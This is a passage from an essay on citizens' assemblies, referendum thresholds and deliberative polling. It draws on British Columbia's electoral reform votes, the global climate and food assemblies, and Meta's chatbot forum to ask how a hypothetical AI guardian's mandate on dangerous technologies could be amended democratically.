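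| Ontario, 2007 | Citizens' assembly | As in British Columbia | 36.9% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The 2004 assembly | As in 2005 | 39.09% |
| British Columbia, 2018 | The government, advised by experts | Simple majority | 38.7% |

The supermajority rule changed the result only once, in 2005, since the other proposals would have lost under any rule. But that near miss was also the reformers' best chance. *Eby mum on calling snap election* (Jäger, 2026) reported in September that electoral reform was not under consideration. The premier, David Eby, had designed the 2018 ballot as attorney general.

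### Why voters who had not deliberated said yes, then no

Researchers surveyed voters in 2005 and 2009. In 2005, those who knew about the assembly were far more likely to vote Yes, for one of two reasons. The larger group, whom the researchers called populists, needed to know that the members were ordinary people who had deliberated fairly, but didn't need to understand STV. The remaining voters wanted to be sure that the members had become competent. This is close to MacKenzie and Warren's hope that a mini-public can act as a trusted adviser.

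Four years later, the assembly's influence on voters had "all but evaporated", according to *Who Killed BC-STV?* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier, 2009), although the proposal was the same. Voters weren't much better informed, answering on average 2.5 out of six factual questions about STV correctly. The largest change was among Liberal voters, whose support fell from about half to one in five, while support among NDP and Green voters fell by less than five points. Liberals had become more favourable to the existing system, which gave their party majorities. Pilon suggests that in 2005 supporters of both main parties had feared another freak result and saw STV as insurance. By 2009 the Liberals had won again and the NDP had recovered, so the insurance seemed less necessary.

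The ballot question had also changed. In 2005 voters answered Yes or No to a system "recommended" by the assembly. According to Pilon, the assembly's members had written that question themselves. In 2009 voters chose between the existing system and one "proposed" by the assembly. Carty and colleagues could explain about two thirds of the fall in support, and they suspected that the new wording contributed to the rest. The unexplained third is about six points, well over twice the margin by which STV had missed in 2005. Even a modest effect of wording could therefore decide a close vote, so an assembly that drafts an amendment should probably write the ballot question too.

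*When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, compares the assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands and concludes that lack of information was central to the defeats. French explains that support in their simulation was much higher when all voters behaved like the well-informed minority. *Dr. Fred Cutler* (2009), a reform campaigner's notes on a talk by one of the survey researchers, reports 80% support in a similar exercise on the 2005 vote, though second-hand notes are weak evidence.

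French objects that the people who bothered to read about the alternative may have been those who already disliked the voting system. In that case, informing everyone else would change fewer minds than the simulation implies. The 2009 survey supports this objection, because Liberals who knew more about STV were no keener on it than other Liberals.

Ontario's referendum is another reason for caution. In *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*, Stephenson and Tanguay (2009) surveyed 1,000 people after the vote. Those familiar with the mixed system were more likely to support it, but the researchers doubted that even a much better information campaign would have brought the proposal to 60%. Too few Ontarians were worried about proportionality. The province hadn't recently had an election won by the party with fewer votes, and its parties mostly avoided the subject.

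Fournier and colleagues recommend using citizens' assemblies as a last resort, when most people already agree that there is a problem. That condition would be hard to meet under an AI guardian. After an accident, everyone would see the case for a new technology limit, but few people would notice the vaccines that an old limit had prevented. Proposals to tighten limits would tend to reach a public that already wanted them, while proposals to loosen limits would more often resemble Ontario's, where voters were unsure why they were being asked to decide.

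The 2018 referendum in British Columbia had a lower threshold and no assembly. In *The 2018 BC Referendum on Electoral Reform*, Cameron, Dias and Ejeckam (2019) think the lack of public deliberation hurt the case for change. They cite a poll in which 76% agreed that politicians have a conflict of interest over voting systems and that future proposals should involve an independent citizens' body. An assembly may have helped, but the 2009 proposal came from one and did less than half a percentage point better. The endorsement of a group that had met five years earlier seems to have helped very little.

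### When the status quo is a ban

A supermajority rule gives votes against change more weight than votes for it. If an amendment needs a share *t* of the vote, its supporters need *t*/(1 − *t*) votes for every vote against, which is one and a half votes at 60% and two at two thirds. Small differences in the threshold can change the result. The three Irish amendments that began in assemblies and won at the polls would all have passed at 60% but failed at two thirds.

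This extra weight protected first-past-the-post in British Columbia, and under a guardian it would protect whatever limits the founders had written, including mistaken ones. In the invented example of the ban on virus research, the guardian would keep enforcing the ban even if 59% of voters wanted the exemption for twelve laboratories.

The argument for protecting a voting system in this way is fairly weak. The assembly wanted citizens to help review STV after three elections, and voters who disliked it could have gone back to the old system. If a bad change would do about as much harm as a good one would do good, it makes sense to adopt any change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. One can still want broad agreement on election rules to stop a winning party from rewriting them for its own benefit, but choosing the assembly by lot already reduces that risk somewhat.

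Dangerous technologies are different because the possible loss may be much larger than the possible gain. Suppose that loosening a limit brings a gain *G* if the technology is safe and a loss *L* if it causes a disaster, and that the probability of disaster is *p*. Loosening is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0, which means *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *L* is 999 times *G*, the probability of disaster has to be below one in 1,000, or 0.1%.

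The same figure applies to adding a ban, which is worthwhile if the probability of disaster without it is above 0.1%. So the formula doesn't directly justify requiring two different majorities. But voters should be more than 99.9% sure that the technology is safe before they loosen the limit, whereas a more than 0.1% chance that it isn't safe is enough reason to impose a new one. A voter who is 95% sure that the twelve laboratories are safe might well vote for the exemption because 95% sounds like a lot, but a 5% chance of disaster is 50 times the threshold.

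A higher threshold for loosening limits than for tightening them would partly correct for such votes. It would also allow for some mistakes lasting longer than others. Voters who wrongly reject the exemption lose some years of vaccines but can vote again, while those who wrongly approve it may be unable to undo the consequences.

### How much a higher threshold could do

Invented numbers can illustrate how far this correction goes. Suppose 100 proposals to loosen limits reach the ballot over a long period, and 90 are safe while ten would cause a disaster. Of the safe proposals, 80% would win a simple majority and 50% would reach 60% of the vote. Voters are more suspicious of the dangerous ones, so only 30% of those would win a simple majority and 5% would reach 60%.

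| | Simple majority | 60% required |
|---|---|---|
| Safe proposals adopted | 72 | 45 |
| Dangerous proposals adopted | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous share of those adopted | 4% | 1.1% |
| Dangerous share if reviewers first block 95% of dangerous proposals | 0.21% | 0.06% |

If a disaster does 999 times as much harm as a safe proposal does good, the dangerous share has to be below 0.1%. The 60% rule is a clear improvement on a simple majority, but by itself it leaves the share about eleven times too high. Careful technical review with a simple majority also leaves it too high. In this example, only the 60% rule and careful review together bring it below 0.1%, and voters then reject 45 safe proposals.

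The result depends on the numbers chosen, and the example assumes that voters can distinguish safe proposals from dangerous ones, as does the jury theorem, a result about when majorities judge better than individuals. A voting rule can reduce a risk severalfold, but it can't make a reckless proposal prudent. Founders worried about catastrophe would do better to work on the review than to raise the threshold from 60% to 70%.

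### A vote share is not a probability

The 0.1% figure concerns how sure people should be, not how many of them should agree, so it doesn't imply that an exemption should need 99.9% of the vote. If everyone thought the laboratories had a 1% chance of causing a disaster but ignored the size of the loss, the exemption might pass unanimously. A simple majority would be enough if everyone had made the calculation above, and a supermajority rule would then count the same caution twice.

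British Columbia's referendums also suggest that vote shares depend on many things besides a proposal's merits. Support for STV fell by 18.6 points in four years even though the proposed system had not changed, and much of the fall came from how Liberal voters felt about their party's prospects. Support for a safety exemption could shift as much depending on who was in government at the time of the vote.

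Even people's judgments of an electoral system's merits depend on the question they are asked. In Ipsos' *No BC-STV Survey* (2009), a poll for the No campaign, 76% called the existing system very or somewhat fair. In the same year, Carty and colleagues found that about three quarters thought it unacceptable for a party to win most of the seats without most of the votes, which the existing system often allows. A referendum result of 57% or 61% on such a subject is a poor measure of the public's confidence.

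One response is to inform voters better before they vote. Gastil and Richards (2013), in *Making Direct Democracy Deliberative through Random Assemblies*, propose attaching randomly selected assemblies to referendums because voters get too little information and too few chances to reflect. If this worked, the guardian's founders would learn more from the result about voters' views of the proposal and less about their views of the government of the day. Informing voters would be a better use of an assembly than relying on its reputation, which in British Columbia didn't last until the second vote.

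### Bans that nobody can lift

The calculation so far treats keeping a ban as safe. That is wrong for research that also protects people. Suppose that without better vaccines there is a probability *q* of a natural pandemic as bad as the laboratory disaster, and that the research would prevent it. Loosening the ban is then worthwhile if

*p* < (*G* + *qL*)/(*G* + *L*)

With *L* still 999 times *G*, a *q* of 1% raises the acceptable probability of a laboratory disaster from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the laboratories' own risk were 0.5%, for example, a rule that makes loosening difficult because mistakes could be catastrophic would protect the more dangerous option.

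The stakes will also change. If doctors developed a drug that worked against most respiratory viruses, *L* might fall to nine times *G*, and a 10% chance of an escape would become tolerable on average. But the mandate would still contain the threshold that the founders chose for a more dangerous world, and they would presumably have made that threshold hard to amend.

The argument from reversibility has a similar weakness. Mistakenly keeping a ban does little harm only if people can lift it fairly soon, and a high threshold makes that less likely. Suppose new limits need a simple majority and removing them takes 60%. Voters could adopt a limit with 51% support and then be unable to remove it when 59% opposed it. After many such votes, the guardian would be enforcing limits that most people no longer wanted. In British Columbia, supporters of STV came close in 2005 and got another chance,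 but by then the conditions that had favoured them were gone.

Founders could reduce this problem by making new limits easy to adopt but subject to a fresh vote after, say, ten years. An automatic expiry date would be risky for the most dangerous technologies, because the ban would lapse if nobody organised the vote. It would be safer to keep each limit in force until the vote takes place, and to let a simple majority remove any limit that a simple majority had added to the mandate. The 60% rule would then apply only to a short list of limits whose removal could plausibly cause a global catastrophe.

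Another option is to test whether support lasts rather than how large it is. An exemption might pass if it won a simple majority twice, four years apart. STV would still have failed, because it lost its majority in 2009. That might have been the right outcome if voters had reconsidered the system, but the surveys suggest that many had only forgotten the assembly or changed their minds about their party. A new assembly should therefore re-examine the evidence before the second vote, and the ballot wording should stay the same.

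The district condition is also worth copying because it stops a few populous places from imposing a change on everyone else. In 2005 it didn't block a proposal that had support almost everywhere. The equivalent for a guardian might be a majority of voters in 60% of countries, which would be 116 of the United Nations' 193 members. The smallest 78 countries could then block an amendment even though they contain only a small fraction of the world's people. That may be acceptable when the amendment would expose them to a risk they can't control, but it is harder to defend when the amendment would add a limit on a danger that someone else faces.

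Someone would also have to decide which rule applies to a given amendment. For example, an amendment that replaced the virus ban with licences and also required licences for bacteria would loosen one limit and tighten another. The simplest answer is to split such proposals into separate questions and treat a change as loosening if it permits anything the mandate now forbids. Judges or an electoral commission could settle disputes. The guardian should not, because it would then be deciding how hard its own rules are to change.

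## Can a random draw speak for the world? The 2021 Global Assembly and its successors

Unlike British Columbia, the world has no list of people to draw names from and no government that could ask for an assembly on everyone's behalf. Organisers have nevertheless drawn two citizens' assemblies from the whole world, one in 2021 on the climate and another in 2026 on food. Neither dealt with a dangerous technology or could change any rule, so they are only analogies for an assembly that proposes amendments to an AI guardian's mandate. They do bear on whether a hundred or so people can resemble the world's population, and on whether anyone has given them the right to speak for it. These questions are separate, because an assembly could be representative without having that right, or have the right without being representative.

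### Choosing 100 people from a map

A group of civil society organisations convened the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis in the autumn of 2021. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how members were chosen. The organisers picked 100 points on the globe at random, weighted by population density using a NASA database. Near each point they looked for a trusted local organisation, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group, to act as "community host". The host then recruited a handful of candidates, ideally door to door and in the street, which also reaches people without a phone or a formal address. A second lottery chose one person per point from the 675 candidates, so that the 100 members together matched the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

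The assembly closely matched the world's population on those traits. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation led from the University of Canberra, reports that half the members were women and that 32% had never attended school or had left before the age of 12, against a target of 32.5%. China and India each had 18 members and about 18% of the world's people. According to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), most members earned less than $10 a day.

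The selection was less random than these figures suggest. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some members told the evaluators that their hosts were friends, or people they had worked with in civil society organisations. Lockdowns made door-knocking impossible in many places, and some hosts were based far from the point on the map. One host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, who might be criminals, and said that recruits had to be people one already knew. People who knew a host had a better chance of a seat than neighbours who didn't, and matching members on age or schooling doesn't correct for this.

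Curato and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a host in a close-knit village can hardly avoid knowing the candidates. It was probably a modest flaw for a declaration on the climate, but it would be more serious under a guardian. A host who picks the six or seven candidates for a place largely decides who can sit for it, and a company that wanted a technology limit removed would have good reason to befriend hosts.

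Ordinary citizens' assemblies have a milder version of this problem. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note that theorists imagine drawing members straight from the population, while organisers draw from people who accept an invitation, using quotas for traits such as education. Their algorithm gives every panel that satisfies the quotas the same chance of selection. On data from real lotteries, its panels were more likely to match a trait left out of the quotas than panels from the algorithms now in wide use. It also keeps the result as unpredictable as possible, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. But it starts from the pool of volunteers, so it can't select anyone whom no host approached.

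### What a hundred members can miss

Even a perfect lottery would leave a lot to chance. Suppose organisers could draw directly from all of humanity, with everyone equally likely to be picked. The probability that a country with 1% of the world's population gets no member among 100 is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a country with 1% of the world's population has about a 0.004% chance of getting no members. The 2021 lottery drew only 100 points, which fell in 49 countries and missed some larger ones, including Japan, Mexico and Vietnam. Singapore and the Palestinian Territories, each with 0.07% of the world's people, got one point each. Japan, with roughly 1.6%, would have had about a one in five chance of missing out under simple random sampling. The lottery also missed Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most.

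Leaving Japan out of an assembly has little effect on its votes. Japan has 1.6% of the world's people, so its absence can shift support for a proposal by at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than the ten-point margin of error for a sample of 100. It matters more that no member can tell the others how a limit works in Japan, and that the absence can affect whether Japanese people see the proposal as partly theirs.

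The size of the assembly has a larger effect on whether its votes reflect what the world would want. If a share *p* of humanity would back a proposal after the same deliberation, the chance that more than half of 100 randomly drawn members back it is

P = Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 100

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 100. The table gives the results for assemblies of two sizes.

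| Share of humanity in favour | Majority of 100 | Two thirds of 100 | Majority of 1,000 | Two thirds of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | under 0.001% | under 0.1% | practically zero |
| 55% | 82% | 1% | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 60% | 97% | 9% | practically certain | under 0.01% |
| 70% | practically certain | 78% | practically certain | 99% |

A proposal that only 45% of humanity would support has about a 13% chance of winning a majority among 100 members. Requiring two thirds of the assembly almost eliminates that risk, but it also blocks most proposals that 60% of the world would support.

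If the assembly only proposes amendments and the world's voters ratify them, backing a text that 45% support wastes a referendum. Turning down a text that 55% support is worse, because it never reaches the voters and the guardian goes on enforcing the old limit. This favours letting the assembly send proposals to ratification by simple majority, with any supermajority required only at the ratification stage. Founders could also draw two separate assemblies and let either send a text to the vote. The chance of a proposal with 55% support being turned down would then fall from 18% to about 3%, since both assemblies would have to reject it. This would also waste more referendums, because the chance that at least one assembly backs a proposal with 45% support would rise from 13% to 25%.

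The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope eventually to draw 1,000 points, which would reduce chance errors but not bias in the pool of participants. Suppose that 45% of humanity would back loosening a limit, but that the figure is 52% among people who know a community host and are willing to spend weeks on video calls. An assembly of 100 would then show a false majority for loosening about 62% of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 about 89% of the time, because a bigger sample more accurately reflects the people who turn up. It would therefore make sense to spend money on reaching reluctant people before adding seats.

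### Sixty-eight hours on video calls

Members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks. According to the organisers' own summary, Global Assembly (2022), 99 of the planned 100 members took part and 98 stayed to the end. This retention is remarkable given how hard it was for some of them to attend. A woman in South America rode a motorbike 12 kilometres to the next village to join her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Others borrowed generators or travelled late at night to places with a working connection. Hosts supplied tablets, microphones and, in one case, vitamins for a member who stayed up late for sessions and got up early for work. Each member received $600, which some had to spend on equipment or on a safe place to connect from.

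The project cost little by the standards of international politics. According to Participedia, it received nearly $1 million from charitable foundations, the Scottish government and One Project. At the same rate of about $10,000 a member, an assembly of 1,000 would cost about $10 million.

The organisers used English as the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Translators sometimes reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A member in South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's translator was adding opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Members who spoke English appeared more confident and tended to dominate. In an assembly on the invented ban on virus research, a careless translator could turn "strains that cannot reproduce outside a laboratory culture" into "harmless strains", and some members would then vote on a different amendment from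 the others.

Curato and colleagues found that members learned a great deal but deliberated much less. Many described the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitator as teacher. They directed their questions to facilitators rather than to each other, and they had few chances to challenge experts, whose testimony was recorded. Members were also very polite. One from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet for fear of offending a Chinese member.

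The evaluators' most important finding about representation is that the members' backgrounds varied more than their arguments did. At recruitment, 32% said that climate change was not a global crisis, almost exactly the target. Yet in the sessions the evaluators studied, nobody denied climate change or made a deep critique of capitalism, although both positions are common in public debate. The expert committee had steered the material towards what could happen within five years, which left little room for radical economic ideas. Many members also felt they hadn't known enough about climate change to answer the recruitment question meaningfully. So the quota matched the world's hasty survey answers, and the organisers could learn little from it about what members would argue.

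The same thing could easily happen with a technology limit. Organisers might reserve a third of the seats for people who say laboratories should never alter viruses. Most of those people would never have thought about the question before, and some would drop the view on the first day. If organisers want the assembly to hear a particular argument, they will probably have to invite a speaker who believes it.

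The difficulties described in the evaluation may be worse than average, because the evaluators deliberately interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds. The Canberra research centre was also a founding partner of the assembly, and Nicole Curato, the evaluation's lead author, had chaired one of its advisory committees. These ties are more reason to discount the evaluators' praise than their criticism.

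### The People's Declaration and COP26

The assembly produced the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Members voted on it clause by clause, and each clause needed a simple majority to pass. If a clause failed, editors rewrote it in light of the objections and members voted again. The members wanted governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, add the right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and outlaw ecocide, meaning the mass destruction of nature.

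Members presented the Declaration on 1 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. It was an interim draft because they had started work less than four weeks earlier, and they revised it in December, after the summit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised the assembly, and its organisers spoke at five events for accredited delegates. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. Mellier and Wilson (2023), who had helped to organise the assembly, reached much the same conclusion in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

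The evaluators give several reasons. Negotiators had no duty to respond. The organisers knew a lot about public participation but much less about climate diplomacy. The question, how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way", was also so broad that it encouraged broad answers. Members of the expert committee had wanted this breadth because they thought citizens could offer moral guidance but not detailed policy.

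Broad answers would be useless as amendments. The evaluators saw members agree on outlawing ecocide without looking closely at how the law would work, but a guardian would need a definition that settled, for instance, whether a hydroelectric dam counted.

### The assembly that followed COP30

On 20 November 2025, Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate summit in Belém launched a Citizens' Track meant to connect local assemblies to a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised ordinary people "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy". The new Global Citizens' Assembly, with some of the same organisers as in 2021, held its first sessions after the summit. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, 105 members met online for 14 three-hour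 sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026.

The organisers had changed the lottery. *The Civic Assembly*, from the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, a preference for at least 60 countries, and slightly better odds for people in the places most vulnerable to climate change. These rules deliberately make the assembly match the world's population less closely. They reflect the idea that the people most affected by a decision deserve more of a say, as Curato and colleagues had suggested after the 2021 lottery missed the Pacific.

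That idea would be hard to apply to the virus ban. People who live near one of the twelve laboratories bear more of the risk, and people in countries with weak hospitals would lose most in a pandemic that a vaccine could have prevented. Extra seats for the first group would make the exemption less likely to pass, while extra seats for the second might make it more likely. Whoever allocated the extra seats would influence the result before the assembly met, which an equal lottery avoids.

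The 2026 assembly's question was narrower, about how people should grow, share and eat food. Members agreed on 22 Calls to Action, some of them fairly exact. One calls for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices rather than output. This suggests that a global assembly can write something close to a rule if asked for one.

Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that every call won at least 85% support, and that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points as members deliberated. Luck in the draw can't explain such wide agreement, because if 70% of people would back a given call after such a process, the chance of 85% support in a random group of 105 is well under one in 1,000. Nearly everyone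 on Earth may agree with the calls after 42 hours of discussion, or members may have been reluctant to spoil a friendly consensus, as some were in 2021. An organiser's own account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

It is still unclear what governments will do with the calls, and Wilson writes that it is up to them whether they listen. *People in the Lead*, the notice for the launch event in Belém, announced an invitation to report back at the UN's mid-year talks in Bonn and at COP31. COP31 ended in November 2026 without agreement on its proposed pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026), so that pact, at least, won't carry the citizens' ideas into UN policy.

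### A Citizens' Track for AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under a General Assembly resolution. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and over 60 ministers attended. Before the meeting, Davies's (2026) *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* had urged the UN to make use of the worldwide public appetite for joining the debate. The Citizens' Track on AI started alongside the Dialogue, at a roundtable in the Geneva Graduate Institute on 7 July, according to its interim secretariat, Connected by Data (2026).

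The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign supported mostly by charities, universities and networks, unlike the climate track, which was launched by the presidency of a UN summit. In September 2026 the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which are local meetings that people organise for themselves. About 1,300 people from at least 41 countries attended such meetings on the climate in 2021. Community assemblies don't choose their participants by lottery, so they can't show what the world as a whole would decide.

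CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the Dialogue's recurring themes. Diplomats can meet that description by inviting companies and campaign groups, without convening an assembly chosen by lot.

### Who gave them the right?

A national assembly usually gets its mandate from a president or a parliament, which asks the question and decides how to respond. Mellier and Wilson argue that a global assembly can't get a mandate this way because nobody is in charge at the global level. A central group of ten people, six of them based in Europe, made the main decisions about the 2021 Global Assembly, whose members came mostly from poorer countries. A committee of experts chose the question. Guterres's endorsement made the assembly better known but didn't oblige any government to read the Declaration.

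A fair draw shows only that the organisers treated people equally, though defenders of sortition might reply that the lottery is itself a source of authority because it gave everyone a roughly equal chance. If a stranger drew a name from a hat to decide the parking rules for a street, the residents could admit that the draw was fair and still ignore the rules, unless they had some reason to accept that a draw should settle the matter and that this stranger should run it.

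The European Citizens' Panels are one example of a mandate across borders. The European Commission convenes the panels, picks their subjects and decides what to do with their recommendations. Organisers draw about 150 people at random from all 27 member states for each panel and provide interpreters. The panels only advise, but the source of their mandate is clear, because the member states created the Commission by treaty and gave it the job of proposing laws.

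Global climate policy has no such institution, though a guardian might. Its founders would have to specify who can amend its mandate, and they could name an assembly. The assembly's authority would then be only as good as theirs. If one company or country built the guardian and imposed it on everyone else, those people would have as little reason to accept the amendment procedure as the original limits. States could provide better authority by treaty, which would also partly answer the diplomat's objection that an assembly cannot consent for them.

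A mandate from a summit's host is weaker, because the next host does not have to honour it. Oliveira's *A Global Citizens’ Assembly could be COP30’s boldest legacy*, written during the Belém summit, already pleads with the following presidency to keep the assembly alive. If a guardian's rules depended on an assembly, the assembly would need its own budget and a basis in a treaty or a clause of the guardian's mandate.

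### Members who cannot speak freely

Any fair draw from the whole world will include many people whose governments punish dissent. The 2021 assembly had members from China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Syria, among others. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event online. Some regional coordinators took legal advice on how to pay their hosts, because official approval for such activities could take at least a year. Most governments could tolerate a general declaration on the climate, but they would care much more about an amendment that affected their weapons research.

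Suppose seats follow population and one government controls 18 of the 100 members. It orders them to back a proposal that 45% of everyone else would support. The proposal then needs only 33 of the other 82 votes for a majority, and its chance of passing rises from 13% to about 84%. A two-thirds rule would stop the bloc from pushing through unpopular proposals, but would help it block popular ones. If those 18 voted no, a proposal would need 67 of the other 82 votes, or 82%.

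Founders could leave such countries out, which would distort the assembly's results much less than a controlled bloc would. If the excluded 18% of humanity differed from the rest by 20 percentage points on some proposal, the expected result would be off by less than four points. But the guardian would enforce its limits on well over a billion people who had no chance of a seat because of something their government did. Drawing the seats from emigrants instead would give those countries representation, but emigrants are an unusual group, and some left because they disagreed with the government.

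It seems better to keep the seats and make control difficult. The 2021 procedures would be a poor model. Members explained their votes when they cast them, often with a community host or translator sitting beside them. Having someone there was a great help to first-time Zoom users, but it would be dangerous for a member whose host needed official permission to operate. A guardian's assembly could use secret ballots, gather members' reasons without names, and hire interpreters who work from another country. It could also meet in person somewhere safe, which would solve the connection problems. None of this protects a member whose family is still at home, but a government would have a harder time punishing its citizens for their votes if it couldn't see them.

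### National assemblies and ratification

Another design would hold an assembly in every country on the same question and link them. Japan would be guaranteed members, people could talk in their own language, and each government could authorise its own assembly in the usual way. An assembly of 100 in each of the UN's 193 member states would involve 19,300 people. At the 2021 cost per member, that would come to about $190 million, though needing less translation would save much of it.

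National assemblies would be worse at drafting than a single global one. If each wrote its own exemption to the virus ban, someone would have to merge as many as 193 texts, and that person would hold much of the power to decide what was proposed. A global assembly could write a draft, send it to the national ones for objections, and then revise it. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh small countries against large ones in the final count. Linking assemblies would also not help people under repressive governments, who would be safer in a global body than in one organised by their own government.

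Ratification can supply some of the mandate the assembly lacks. Voters who had never heard of the assembly could read its text and adopt it, and their approval wouldn't depend on who had organised the draw. Founders could require both a majority of voters worldwide and the consent of a set share of states, so that a government could object on behalf of its territory and a population could support something its government would rather ignore. This suits an assembly that only proposes, because people can accept or reject each text without having to accept a hundred strangers as their rulers.

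However, the approval depends on an honest vote, and a government that doesn't hold free elections could announce any result it liked in a referendum on the guardian's mandate. Observers could refuse to certify that country's count, but its people would then lose their say at this stage too. A guardian with the worldwide surveillance that Goertzel imagined could check the ballots itself, but it would then be checking a vote on its own rules.

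## What deliberation changes: the evidence from deliberative polls

When members of the 2026 global assembly agreed so widely, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had changed their minds or were only being polite. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll, which makes this easier to judge. Organisers survey a random sample of people in private, let them study and discuss a subject, and survey them again without asking for a joint recommendation. The polls below dealt with ordinary politics and chatbots, so they are only analogies for a vote on a limit that an AI guardian enforces.

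### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure.

1. Organisers draw a stratified random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. A committee of people with opposing views checks a written briefing for accuracy and balance. The briefing gives arguments for and against each proposal.
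3. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups, whose moderators have learned not to hint at their own opinions.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group fills in both questionnaires at about the same times but gets no briefing and no discussion.

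With a control group, researchers can estimate the effect of the whole process as

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If a laboratory accident made the news between the two surveys, it would affect both groups, and the subtraction would remove it.

Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals that somebody else has written, whereas members of a citizens' assembly draft their own. There is no show of hands in a poll, so participants are under less pressure to go along with the group. In the invented example of the virus ban, a poll could measure how many people would support the exemption for twelve laboratories once they understood it. But if most of them would rather have exempted six, the poll wouldn't reveal this unless the questionnaire included a question about it. A poll could therefore test an amendment that an assembly had written,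 but it couldn't replace the assembly.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met for a long weekend in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and they rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Democrats and Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale on 26 of these proposals, and some of the changes on those were very large.

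| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

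The control group barely changed. The two parties ended up significantly closer together, or on the same side, on 19 of the 26 proposals. Members of each party also felt 13 or 14 points warmer towards the other on a 100-point scale.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have predicted the opposite in many settings, because discussion tends to make people more extreme when they mostly hear arguments for their own side and compare themselves with like-minded friends. Fishkin's design mixes the groups, balances the arguments and keeps the final answers private, and the Dallas results suggest that this is enough to prevent the effect.

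Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26 proposals. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay put or move down. But the narrowing was still significant on all 26 when the researchers compared it with the control group, so the limits of the scale can't explain all of it.

NORC has since helped run the same kind of event online. Its *America in One Room* lists a 2021 event on climate and energy, with over 900 people, and a 2023 event on democratic reform, with 582 voters.

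### What people told Meta about chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, used deliberative polling in 2022 for a forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Noema counts nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries, while Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* says more than 6,300 and calls it the first global deliberative poll. By either count, it was over 60 times as large as the global citizens' assemblies, a size that is much easier to reach when participants don't have to agree on a text.

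*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures for the next forum, held on a weekend in October 2023. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 other people served as controls. Participants met in video calls with an automated moderator to discuss how chatbots should treat their users.

Participants learned something, but not a great deal. The share of the Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 40% to 60%. In Brazil it rose only from 25% to 33%. After a weekend on the subject, just 37% of the Americans could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, up from 30%, and the Brazilians did slightly worse on that question than before.

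Opinion changed most clearly on letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations without telling them. The last three columns of the table are in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 34% | 25% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
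| Spain | 45% | 38% | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 44% | 34% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Control groups, which held no discussions, showed about half of the German change and more than a third of the American change. The difference between German participants and controls is not statistically significant. Without control groups, Meta would have credited the forum with changes that would have happened anyway.

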